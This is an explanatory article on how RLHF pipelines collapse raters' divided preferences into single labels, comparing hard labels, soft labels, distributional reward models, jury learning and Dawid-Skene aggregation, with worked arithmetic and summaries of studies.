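# Soft labels, distributional reward models and jury learning for subjective preferences

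## What is lost when raters' preferences become one label?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI assistant on people's judgments of its responses. A developer shows raters (many papers call them annotators) two responses to the same request, records which one they prefer, and adjusts the assistant to produce more responses of that kind.

Developers rely on RLHF most for qualities that are hard to state as a rule, such as tone, format and length, and raters often disagree about those qualities. Ordinary training data still hold only one answer per comparison. The usual procedure removes the disagreement in small steps, some of them before training starts. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep it, including soft labels, distributional reward models and jury learning.

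### From comparisons to a trained assistant

In the basic recipe described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), raters compare pairs of responses from a language model that can already follow instructions. They often use a graded scale, such as a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early interface at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, had eight points and so no midpoint for a tie. Anthropic, like other developers, reduced each rating to a binary signal, A or B, before training on it, which discarded how strongly the rater preferred one response.

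The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, which scores responses in the raters' place. Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than people could supply by hand. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a request and a response. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula from 1952, connects these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

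Suppose A and B are two responses to the same request, with scores r_A and r_B. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is P = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead for A gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Because P depends only on the difference between the scores, adding 100 to both doesn't change it, so you can't tell from P whether both responses are good or both are bad.

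The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means minimising the loss −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points, and it keeps falling as the lead grows. If all the recorded choices for a pair favour the same response, that pair therefore always pushes the two scores further apart, and only the other pairs and the limits on training keep the gap from growing.

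The last step is to train the assistant itself, called the policy. The policy generates responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Some methods, notably direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons, but they solve the same optimization problem. Raters take no part in this stage, so if the comparisons contain no trace of a minority's preferences, nothing later in the procedure can restore them.

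### Ten raters and three records

Lambert shows two answers to the question of how to sleep better. One is a single sentence of advice, and the other is a plan with headings, steps for tonight and daily habits. Suppose ten raters compare two such answers, and six prefer the short one while four prefer the detailed one. The developer can record these preferences in three ways.

| Record | Contents for this pair | What nobody can recover from it |
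|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 (the concise answer wins) | The size of the minority, who was in it, how much anyone cared |
| Soft label | 0.6 for concise, 0.4 for detailed | Who was in the minority, how much anyone cared |
| Disaggregated labels | Raters 1 to 10: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | How much anyone cared |

A hard label is a single answer for the item, usually the one that most raters gave. In the example, six of the ten raters preferred the concise answer, so the label is 1, just as it would be if all ten had agreed. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), developers commonly train reward models to predict the majority label and filter out or down-weight the items on which raters disagree most. The resulting score doesn't show whether any raters disagreed. A lead of about 0.4 points for the concise answer would match the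 actual split, since sigmoid(0.405) is 0.6, but training on the hard label pushes the lead well past that.

A soft label records the share of raters who prefer each answer but not who those raters are, which matters once there is more than one item. Suppose ten raters compare answers to ten requests, and each request splits them six to four in favour of the concise answer. The soft labels are the same whether the same four raters want detail every time or the minority rotates evenly. With a fixed minority, an assistant that follows the majority disappoints those four raters on all ten requests and the other six on none. With a rotating minority, it disappoints every rater on four requests.

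Losses can also add up across different qualities. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and who gets an assistant that fits on none of them. For example, if each quality splits people 60 to 40 and the three splits are independent, only about 22% of people are in the majority on all three, and about 6% are in the minority on all three. Real tastes are surely correlated, which would change both figures by an amount that can't be calculated from the shares alone.

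Disaggregated labels record each rater's judgment separately, so an analyst can follow the same person from item to item. Such data are scarce for assistants. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of differences between groups of raters, had to leave out HelpSteer2, a widely used preference dataset from Nvidia, because its published scores are aggregated and carry no rater identities. Keeping the votes separate is also not enough, because the raters' identities make a difference only if a model takes them as input. An ordinary reward model takes only the request and the response. If the developer trains it on all ten votes, their losses add up to exactly ten times the loss on the soft label, and the fitted scores are the same.

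Even ten separate votes don't show how strongly each rater felt. The six who chose the concise answer may have only slightly preferred it, while the four who chose the detailed answer found the concise one useless. On an eight-point scale with four grades of preference on each side, that could mean six votes of grade 1 against four of grade 4, for totals of 6 and 16. The higher total doesn't establish that the detailed answer should win, because adding grades assumes that a 4 means the same thing to every rater, and nothing in the data guarantees that. But without the grades, a developer can't consider whether the minority's stronger preference should outweigh the majority's.

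A vote for one response also leaves open whether the other was acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden Consensus* with 20 participants in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not, without having to choose a winner. On 79% of the prompts, at least two of the responses were each accepted by two or more participants. With only three raters per prompt, this figure is rough, but it suggests that forcing raters to pick one winner can discard a response that most of them find acceptable.

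The example of the concise and detailed answers is invented, but real raters do disagree about length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants rated responses from 21 language models. In their written comments, 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. The search rules found only about a fifth of such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. Participants also differed more consistently on length than on any of the other eleven features measured. The average participant rewarded extra length, with a weight of 0.23 on the study's scale, but the standard deviation between participants was 0.17. Someone about 1.4 standard deviations below the average would give extra length no credit. The average preference for longer answers may well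 be out of date, since the median response in PRISM was only 57 words long.

### An early format that could have held the split

The format for storing a divided vote is as old as the modern version of the pipeline. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained programs to play Atari games and to control simulated robots by asking people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. They stored each comparison as two clips together with a distribution μ over the two, and for each pair they minimised

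−[μ(1) log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ(2) log P(clip 2 preferred)]

This expression would work unchanged with values of 0.6 and 0.4. In practice, μ put all its weight on the clip the person chose. If the person called the clips equally good, each got one half, and if the person could not compare them, the researchers dropped the pair. An even split therefore represented one person's indifference, never disagreement within a group. Christiano and colleagues modelled inconsistent answers as error, by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds at random. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preferences to improve a model of an environment's dynamics, still describes preference labels as 0, 1 or 0.5, with 0.5 for "equally preferred".

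### Why a dissenting rater need not be mistaken

Discarding the minority view makes sense for some questions. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, some options really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of which are better. In the second, voters' preferences are idiosyncratic, and the vote is meant to find a compromise.

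In the eighteenth century, Condorcet modelled votes as noisy estimates of a correct answer. In his model, each voter ranks two options correctly with some probability above one half. Suppose that this probability is 0.7, that the voters judge independently, and that ten raters split six to four over which of two responses correctly names the capital of Italy. If both responses were equally likely to be right beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority's choice are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. More raters would make the answer more certain. Once the correct answer is known, the dissenting votes are just errors, so a hard label loses no useful information.

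If raters split the same way over the concise and detailed answers, adding more raters would measure the division more exactly, and perhaps show it to be 57 to 43, but they would not converge on a correct length. Lambert makes a similar contrast between asking which of two assistants' poems about an optimistic goldfish is better and asking who is president of the United States. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts majority labels where people largely agree on the answer. Elsewhere, Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because the latter implies that the views cannot all be valid, and treats errors such as slips of attention as a separate category.

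Philosophers of language call such cases faultless disagreement. In an example from *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says that aubergines are tasty, Margaret says that they are not, and neither seems to be making an error. According to Kolbel, in *Faultless disagreement*, most people think that such disagreements exist, at least on matters of taste. Those who accept an argument that they are impossible have to explain the apparent cases away. We can train an assistant without settling that dispute. It is enough that a response can be good for one person and not for another, because a person's approval is what makes it good for them. A rater who votes for the detailed answer then correctly reports what suits them, and six votes for the other answer are no evidence against that report.

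However, few comparisons are purely a matter of taste. A rater who picks a concise answer for its brevity may miss that it leaves out a warning every reader needs. Preferences for length can also reflect beliefs about accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places rating tasks on a scale from counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document to making judgments that draw on a person's own background and beliefs. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some votes may not express a preference at all.

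The ordinary procedure treats every point on this scale alike. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) distinguishes predicting preferences over new responses from combining the preferences of people who differ. Research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on prediction, which is reasonable if raters do not meaningfully disagree. When they do, fitting the reward model still combines their preferences, using a voting rule that no one chose. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this rule can smooth away rare but important preferences.

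Soft labels keep the share of raters in the minority on each item. Distributional reward models keep a spread of scores for each response, so a response that some people love and others dislike no longer looks the same as one that everybody finds mediocre. Jury learning keeps the individual raters. It models each of them and lets someone specify which raters or groups decide. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Jury Learning* for detecting toxic comments.

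## How does a model learn from soft labels?

A classifier or reward model outputs a probability, for example 0.7 that a rater prefers the concise answer. Ordinary training compares this probability with a target of 0 or 1. Soft-label training keeps the same procedure but uses the share of votes as the target, so it moves the model's output toward that share instead of toward 0 or 1.

### The loss and its gradient

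Let q be the predicted probability that a rater prefers the concise answer. If six of ten raters preferred it, the soft-label cross-entropy loss is

L = −[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)]

The model computes q from an unbounded number z, the logit, with q = sigmoid(z). The derivative of L with respect to q is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), and the derivative of q with respect to z is q(1 − q). Multiplying them gives the gradient that drives training:

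dL/dz = −0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = q − 0.6

Training moves z in the opposite direction to this gradient. At q = 0.5 the gradient is −0.1, so z rises, and at q = 0.88 it is 0.28, so z falls. z stays where it is only at q = 0.6, where the gradient is zero. With a hard label of 1, the gradient is q − 1, which never reaches zero.

Even at q = 0.6, the loss is 0.67 and not zero. This remainder is the entropy of the vote, which measures how evenly the raters split. Anything above it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the share of votes p and the prediction q:

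KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Training can't change the votes, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence.

Training on the ten votes separately gives the same average gradient, since six votes contribute q − 1 each and four contribute q.

Soft labels and separate votes can lead to different predictions when items have unequal numbers of votes. Suppose three of five raters prefer the concise answer on one item, 90 of 100 prefer it on another, and the model can't distinguish the items, so it gives both the same q. With soft labels each item counts once and the best q is 0.75, whereas with separate votes each vote counts once and the best q is 93/105, or about 0.89. Counting every vote makes sense if the extra votes only make the measured share more precise. It is riskier if the developer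 collects extra votes only where the first raters disagreed, because the contested items then dominate training. The developer can get either result from either format by weighting the items.

### How many raters a share needs

If 60% of a large population prefers the concise answer, the share who prefer it in a random sample of n raters has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/n). That is about 0.22 with five raters, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. A majority of five raters will favour the less popular, detailed answer about 32% of the time. All five will agree about 9% of the time, which makes the item look uncontested.

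This noise does less harm in training than you might expect from the figures, because it has no consistent direction. In a thousand similar comparisons with one vote each, about 600 votes will favour the concise answer, and a model can learn that share of 0.6 as long as it doesn't memorise single items. Taking the majority vote before training does more damage. If five raters judge each comparison, the majority favours the concise answer on about 68% of them, and with 101 raters it does so on about 98%. Adding raters therefore makes a model trained on majority labels exaggerate the preference more, while it makes soft labels more accurate.

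In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) found that about six raters per item can be enough for soft labels to help. They asked 480 people to label images of digits and trained small networks on the votes. Because new votes can improve a dataset by correcting wrong labels, they also trained networks on the majority label from the same votes. On handwritten digits that raters disagreed about, one network's KL divergence was 0.67 with soft labels and 1.66 with majority labels. On digits that everyone agreed about, it was about 0.18 with either. Soft labels therefore helped where raters disagreed, although doubt about whether a digit is a 1 or a 7 is very different from a difference of taste.

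Asking each rater for probabilities can also reduce the number of raters needed. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tested this on small photographs of animals and vehicles. Models trained on probabilities from about six raters per image did almost as well on other images as models trained on single votes from about 51, with a cross-entropy of 1.37 against 1.33. Models trained on hard labels scored 2.03. The reduction would probably be smaller for matters of taste. When a rater can't tell whether a blurry photograph shows a truck or a car, other people are likely to be unsure too. But a rater may be quite sure they like short answers and have no idea how many people agree.

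### Smoothing and distillation

Label smoothing and distillation, two common training techniques, also use targets between 0 and 1, but those targets don't come from raters' votes. Label smoothing mixes every hard label with an even spread over the options. With two options and a smoothing strength of 0.1, each target of 1 becomes 0.95, whether the raters split six to four or agreed completely. Distillation takes its targets from another model, the teacher, so they reflect human disagreement only as well as the teacher's outputs do.

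*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared smoothing with soft labels built from raters' answers and their stated confidence. On tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the soft labels gave an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 73.7, against 73.1 for hard labels and 68.8 for smoothed ones. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.107 with soft labels, 0.198 with hard labels and 0.167 with smoothed ones. On a second dataset, about COVID-19 disinformation, smoothing reduced this gap as much as the soft labels did. Both test sets contained only items with confident, agreed labels, so the experiment shows that soft labels can help a model find a single right answer but doesn't test whether the model can predict disagreement among raters.

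Pavlovic and colleagues ran a test closer to distillation. They asked people to relabel a set of deliberately ambiguous digits that a model had labelled. The majority label changed on about a third of the images. Networks trained on the model's labels fitted them easily, but the networks' confidence was almost unrelated to how unsure people were.

### What soft metrics measure and miss

Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's top answer matches the majority's. Plank argues that research on label variation needs measures beyond accuracy, and several measures now compare the whole predicted distribution with the raters' votes. The table shows four predictions for an item on which 60% of raters prefer the concise answer.

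| Predicted share | Matches the majority? | Soft accuracy | Squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Yes | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.15 | 1.18 |

Soft accuracy is the overlap between the two distributions. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) borrowed the idea from satellite image analysis, where one patch of ground can be part water and part land. The prediction of 0.45 scores better than 0.90 on all three soft measures, although only 0.90 matches the majority. The measures differ most on extreme predictions, since the KL divergence grows without limit as the predicted share approaches 0 or 1.

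Another measure, entropy correlation, is high when the model is less certain on items where raters split more evenly. It can't show whether the model favors the same label as most raters, because a 40/60 split has the same entropy as a 60/40 split.

Sampling noise affects all these scores. Even a perfect prediction of 0.6 has an average KL divergence of about 0.12 when measured against shares from five raters, and about 0.005 with a hundred raters. A model can therefore look mediocre because the test data have few votes per item.

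It's also uncertain how well soft metrics match people's judgments of prediction quality. Kurniawan and colleagues showed 18 lawyers pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied to a client's problem, and asked which prediction was more accurate. For predictions from RoBERTa, a small language model, the lawyers' judgments correlated about equally with a soft score (0.80) and the corresponding hard score (0.79). For the larger LLaMA 3, the correlations were 0.34 for the soft score and 0.00 for the hard score, and neither was statistically significant.

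In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) object that soft metrics measure how well predictions match the votes, not how good the resulting decisions are. They propose weighting each wrong decision by how lopsided the vote was. One of their classifiers for toxic comments was wrong on 5.3% of items but received only 1.8% of the possible penalty, because most of its errors were on comments that had divided the raters. This weighting is reasonable if a split vote means that either answer is defensible, but it can be misleading for an assistant's style. When people split six to four over length, either choice disappoints at least four in ten of them, yet the penalty is small because the vote was close.

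### Evidence from classification

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues at Microsoft directly compared soft and hard labels in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2026). They turned each text or image into numbers with a fixed pretrained model and trained only a small network on those numbers. They trained one version on the full vote distribution and another on the majority label, tuned the settings for each, and repeated the best settings with ten random seeds.

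| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, hard to soft | KL divergence, hard to soft | Reduction in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 100 | 51.8% to 55.3% | 0.367 to 0.319 | 13% |
| POPQUORN (how polite is a text?) | 6.7 | 52.0% to 52.0% | 0.430 to 0.361 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10H, ambiguous images | 50 | 78.5% to 78.1% | 0.596 to 0.406 | 32% |

Soft labels reduced KL divergence by about 20% on average. The abstract gives 32%, but that figure fits only the images. Accuracy rose significantly on ChaosNLI and barely changed on the other two datasets.

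The lower KL divergence is partly expected, because soft-label training minimises it, while hard labels push the model towards certainty. Entropy correlation is better evidence that the model learned which items divide people. It rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images. Those are clear gains, but the model's uncertainty still follows human disagreement only loosely.

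Singh and colleagues also wrongly argue that reversing the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence would favour a model that puts all its probability on one answer. For votes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they say the prediction (1, 0, 0) minimises the reverse divergence. That prediction gives a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51, but a prediction equal to the votes gives zero. Reverse KL favours a single answer only when the model can't represent the full distribution. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, which used the forward order.

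Kurniawan and colleagues tested more broadly, comparing 14 training methods on six datasets about topics such as hate speech, misogyny and moral sentiment. Training on soft labels and training on each vote separately, two of the simplest methods, did best. Both beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. They also generally did better than more elaborate methods, such as weighting items by how reliable their raters seemed or training directly on a soft metric. Most exceptions came from hard metrics or a small Arabic dataset with three raters per item.

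With LLaMA 3, separate votes did better than soft labels on two of the datasets. The results can differ even though the average gradient is equal, because the votes on an item reach the model at different steps of training. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from this looser target, but they didn't test the explanation. Separate votes also made the ChaosNLI training data a hundred times larger. But among 13 methods used with LLaMA 3, the lawyers ranked soft labels first, majority labels fourth and separate votes eighth.

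The Learning with Disagreements competition also raises the possibility that the best way to predict a share may be to predict the individual votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict each rater's answer. The organisers scored predictions with measures of distance instead of cross-entropy. For irony, they added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For ratings on a scale, they used the Wasserstein distance, which also depends on how far apart the ratings are, so predicting 5 instead of 6 counts as a smaller error than predicting 1.

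The three teams with the best overall results on soft labels all predicted individual answers first and computed the shares from them. On irony, the winning system missed each share by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.26 for predicting the most common distribution for every item. However, a team that predicted the shares directly, without information about the raters, tied for first on irony.

The test also favoured systems that had learned the habits of individual raters. Each irony item had about five raters, and every rater in the test data had appeared in the training data. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict how a wider population would split.

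*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second, which gave a language model ten of a rater's earlier answers and asked it to predict that rater's answer to a new item. The models reproduced some raters' habits, such as one rater's preference for the middle of the scale. They also often predicted that all raters would agree on items that looked simple but had divided them. In one such item, a user reminisces about old Indian coins and another replies, "How old are you?" More than half of the raters called the reply ironic.

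### Soft labels in a reward model

None of these datasets contains comparisons between an assistant's responses, but the loss carries over directly. In a Bradley-Terry model, the logit z is the score gap r_A − r_B. The gradient is zero when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) equals the share of votes for A, which means that

r_A − r_B = log(p/(1 − p))

If 60% of annotators prefer one response, training on the soft label moves the gap between the two responses' scores toward 0.41. A 90% share gives a gap of 2.20, and an even split gives zero, so the scores are closer together when annotators disagree more. If the gap for the 60% item grows to 2, training reduces it.

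A unanimous vote still has no finite target, and with few raters many votes will be unanimous by chance. Kang and Mussmann solve the same problem, which arises when they turn votes into costs, by adding one imaginary vote to each side. Five votes out of five then give a gap of 1.79 and ten out of ten give 2.40, so the larger sample counts as stronger evidence. A developer could make the same correction before training a reward model.

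*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several reward functions to represent a divided population. It contrasts the usual Bradley-Terry approach, which treats votes as noisy signs of one underlying reward, with soft-label training, which tries to reproduce the observed vote shares. Soft-label training can use any proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true share. The paper uses squared error, whose gradient with respect to the score gap is 2q(1 − q)(q − p), where q is the predicted share and p is the observed share. This gradient becomes very small when q is close to 0 or 1, so squared error corrects overconfident predictions more slowly than cross-entropy does.

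One score per response can't reproduce every pattern of votes. If 60% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the score gap is 0.41 in each comparison. The gap between A and C is then 0.81, so the model must predict that 69% prefer A to C. If the real share is 50%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. A small gap can also mean either that people differ sharply or that nearly everyone finds the two responses about equally good.

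There is little direct evidence on how well this works for reward models. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes learning from rankings of preference strength, and tests two versions of soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss as an alternative, one with the mean vote as the target and one with the level of agreement among raters. It concludes that soft labels can be difficult to use effectively, even when the agreement data are clean. The derivation guarantees that the correct share minimises the loss, but not that a model will predict the share correctly for responses it has never seen.

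### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reward model to supply a score gap. Instead, it uses the change in the policy's own probabilities since the start of training:

h = β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy produces response A, π₀(A) is the same probability for the starting model, and β controls how far the policy may move from the starting model. The predicted preference for A is q = sigmoid(h). *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) writes the DPO loss as the cross-entropy between q and a label of 0 or 1, with a separate label for each objective. Replacing the label with 0.6 gives conservative DPO, where the gradient of the loss is zero at h = 0.41.

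*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the same number differently, multiplying h by 2p − 1 inside the ordinary DPO loss. The factor is 0.2 for a share of 0.6, 0.9 for a share of 0.95, and zero for an even split, so an evenly split pair has no effect. At the start of training, when h is zero, a share of 0.6 gives a push of 0.1 under both methods, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO then slows down and stops at the observed share, while geometric averaging never stops because its loss keeps falling as h grows. Geometric averaging uses the vote share to set how much a pair counts, not as a target for the model to reproduce.

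Geometric averaging produced better responses in the paper's experiments. On a dataset of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film, its responses beat GPT-4's in 72% of comparisons, compared with 66% for ordinary DPO and 36% for conservative DPO. Yet conservative DPO was the best on average at predicting which of two plans the judge would prefer. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text.

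These results don't show which method suits a divided public. The soft labels came from one AI model's confidence in its choice, not from a vote among people, and the same model judged the final responses. With a single judge, there is no minority to serve, and a policy that always produces the judge's favourite response will win. The researchers leave tests with human votes to future work.

Conservative DPO doesn't make an assistant divide its answers six to four either. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the concise and the detailed answer, and training fits the share of 0.6 exactly. The odds of the concise answer are then (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, which matches the vote. With β = 0.1, the value at which ordinary DPO did best on the everyday plans, they are about 58 to 1, so the policy gives the concise answer 98% of the time. The same arithmetic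 applies to a separate reward model with a soft-label score gap of 0.41 if the developer then trains the policy with the corresponding penalty for moving away from the starting model.

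## How can differences of taste be told from mistakes?

A soft label of 0.6 gives every vote the same weight, including votes from raters who misread the request or clicked without reading. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) argue in *NUTMEG* that models trained on unaggregated votes probably give such mistakes too much weight. The effect depends on how common the mistakes are. If 20% of votes are random clicks, an observed split of 60 to 40 reflects a real split of 62.5 to 37.5. If half are random, the real split is 70 to 30, and if 80% are random, everyone who read the responses preferred the concise answer.

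In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) describe three raters who labelled the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two of them marked an emotion in 1,593 and 1,369 sentences, and the third in only 184. The third rater had left similar gaps in other research tasks, so Ohman and Koufakou attributed the blanks to low engagement and treated them as missing. If they had counted blanks as votes against, a sentence that the other two raters marked as sad and the third left blank would have had a soft label of 0.67 for sadness instead of 1. Blanks are easy to spot, but when a rater has to choose between two responses, a careless choice looks the same as a careful one.

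### Four sources of the same split

Suppose a large group of raters splits 60 to 40 between the concise and the detailed answer about sleeping better. Any of these could be the reason:

- Taste: 60% of the raters always prefer short answers to such questions, and 40% always prefer detail.
- An ambiguous request: some raters imagine a person who can't sleep tonight, others a person with months of insomnia. They would agree if the request said which.
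- Inconsistency: every rater is close to indifferent and picks the concise answer six times in ten, depending on mood or on what catches their eye.
- Error: the detailed answer recommends an unsafe dose of a sleeping pill, and 40% of the raters miss it. They would change their vote if someone pointed it out.

The soft label is 0.6 in all four cases. Two raters picked at random also agree equally often, 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so recruiting more raters for the same question doesn't help tell the cases apart. Asking the same rater twice does, because a rater with a fixed taste gives the same answer both times, while an inconsistent one does so only 52% of the time.

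Disagreements between raters usually reflect a mix of taste and error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a rater's answer as depending on the item's shared meaning, the rater's stable reading of it, the item's difficulty, the rater's general habits and momentary noise. If each rater votes only once on each item, nobody can separate the stable reading from the noise.

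### The Dawid-Skene method

The classic way to clean up divided votes assumes that every item has one true answer. Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from conflicting records, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Each rater gets a table of error rates, which holds the probability of each answer they might give for each possible true answer. Nobody knows the true answers or the tables at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

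1. Guess the true answer to each item from the votes, for example by taking the vote shares as probabilities.
2. Fill in each rater's table by comparing their votes with the guesses.
3. Guess the true answers again, giving more weight to raters whose tables show fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for step 3. The probability that A is the true answer is proportional to

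π(A) × θ₁(v₁ | A) × θ₂(v₂ | A) × …

where π(A) is the overall frequency of A as a true answer, and θ₁(v₁ | A) is the probability, from rater 1's table, of the vote that rater 1 gave if A is true. Multiplying the terms assumes that raters err independently of each other once the true answer is fixed.

To see what this does to a minority, suppose ten raters compare many pairs of responses, labelled A and B in random order. In half the pairs, one response has an obvious fault and everyone prefers the other. In the rest, the responses differ only in length, and six raters prefer the concise one while four prefer the detailed one. Each rater also mistakenly picks the response they like less in 5% of pairs.

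In the first tables, which start from the vote shares, the six have an estimated accuracy of about 75% and the four about 67%. For a length pair that splits six to four, the odds that the concise answer is "true" are then (0.75/0.25)⁶ × (0.33/0.67)⁴, or about 45 to 1 using unrounded accuracies, so one round raises the estimated probability from 60% to 98%. When the estimates converge, the six are at about 95% and the four at about 50%, because the four match the supposed truth on nearly all the obvious pairs and almost none of the length pairs. The votes of the four now have no effect, since they multiply the odds by (0.5/0.5)⁴ = 1, and the odds for the concise answer are 19⁶ to 1, or about 47 million to 1.

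*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual quality score for a rater as the average of the table's entries for correct answers. The four raters would score 0.5, the same as someone tossing a coin, although they are as careful as the other six. A developer who removes low-scoring raters would remove everyone who likes detail.

GLAD, a later method, also estimates how hard each item is. This doesn't solve the problem, because GLAD would treat a pair whose raters disagree about length as a hard question with one right answer.

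Assuming one true answer is sound for factual questions, such as what Italy's capital is, even when the fact is hard to see. *DAiSEE* (2016) used Dawid-Skene to settle how bored or engaged people in short videos were, and a person in a video has some level of boredom whatever the raters think. But the raters' errors still have to be roughly independent. If four raters all learned the same wrong fact, the method counts their votes as four separate pieces of evidence.

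### Asking the same rater again

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated ratings to remove inconsistency from a vote share. They define a rater's primary label as the answer the rater would give most often if they judged an item many times without remembering earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a single vote differs from it. With two options, a rater's two votes match if neither differs or if both do, so the rate of changed answers is

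r = 1 − [(1 − f)² + f²] = 2f − 2f²

Solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. If an answer's share of the votes is p, the share of raters who have it as their primary label is

p* = (p − f)/(1 − 2f)

Gordon and colleagues applied this to the Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments labelled as toxic or not, which included 100,696 repeated ratings. Few comments had enough repeats to analyse alone, so the researchers pooled comments with similar splits. Where 55% to 60% of the votes were for "toxic", raters changed their answer 29% of the time, which makes f about 0.18. Correcting for this changes a 60 to 40 split to about 65 to 35, so most of the disagreement was stable. If inconsistency alone had caused the 60 to 40 split, raters would have changed their answer 48% of the time, f would have been 0.4, and the corrected share would have been 100%.

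They then asked how well any classifier could do if each rater's stable opinion counted as the correct answer for that rater. They measured this with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. An ideal classifier that always predicts the majority label scores 1.0 against majority labels but only 0.73 against the stable opinions. The paper contrasts this 0.73 with the 0.95 that published classifiers reach on majority labels, but 0.73 is a ceiling, not a real system's score. A real classifier they tested scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the stable opinions.

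The ideal classifier scores 0.70 against the raw votes, before any correction for raters' inconsistency. The correction recovers only about 0.04 of the 0.30 lost, though it probably removes too little noise. Some raters had judged the same comment three or more times, so their primary labels could be estimated directly. In that subset, the correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy.

In the 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on their personal history and one that didn't. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". By Gordon and colleagues' formula, f is at most about 0.2 overall and 0.29 for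 slight preferences. It could be lower, because a participant who switched to "about the same" also counted as changing sides. With f at those limits, correcting a 60 to 40 split for inconsistency would make it 67 to 33 overall and 74 to 26 for slight preferences. The sample is small, but the results suggest that inconsistency may matter more for mild preferences, which are likely to be common in matters of style. The researchers dealt with the problem by testing their reward model only on strong preferences.

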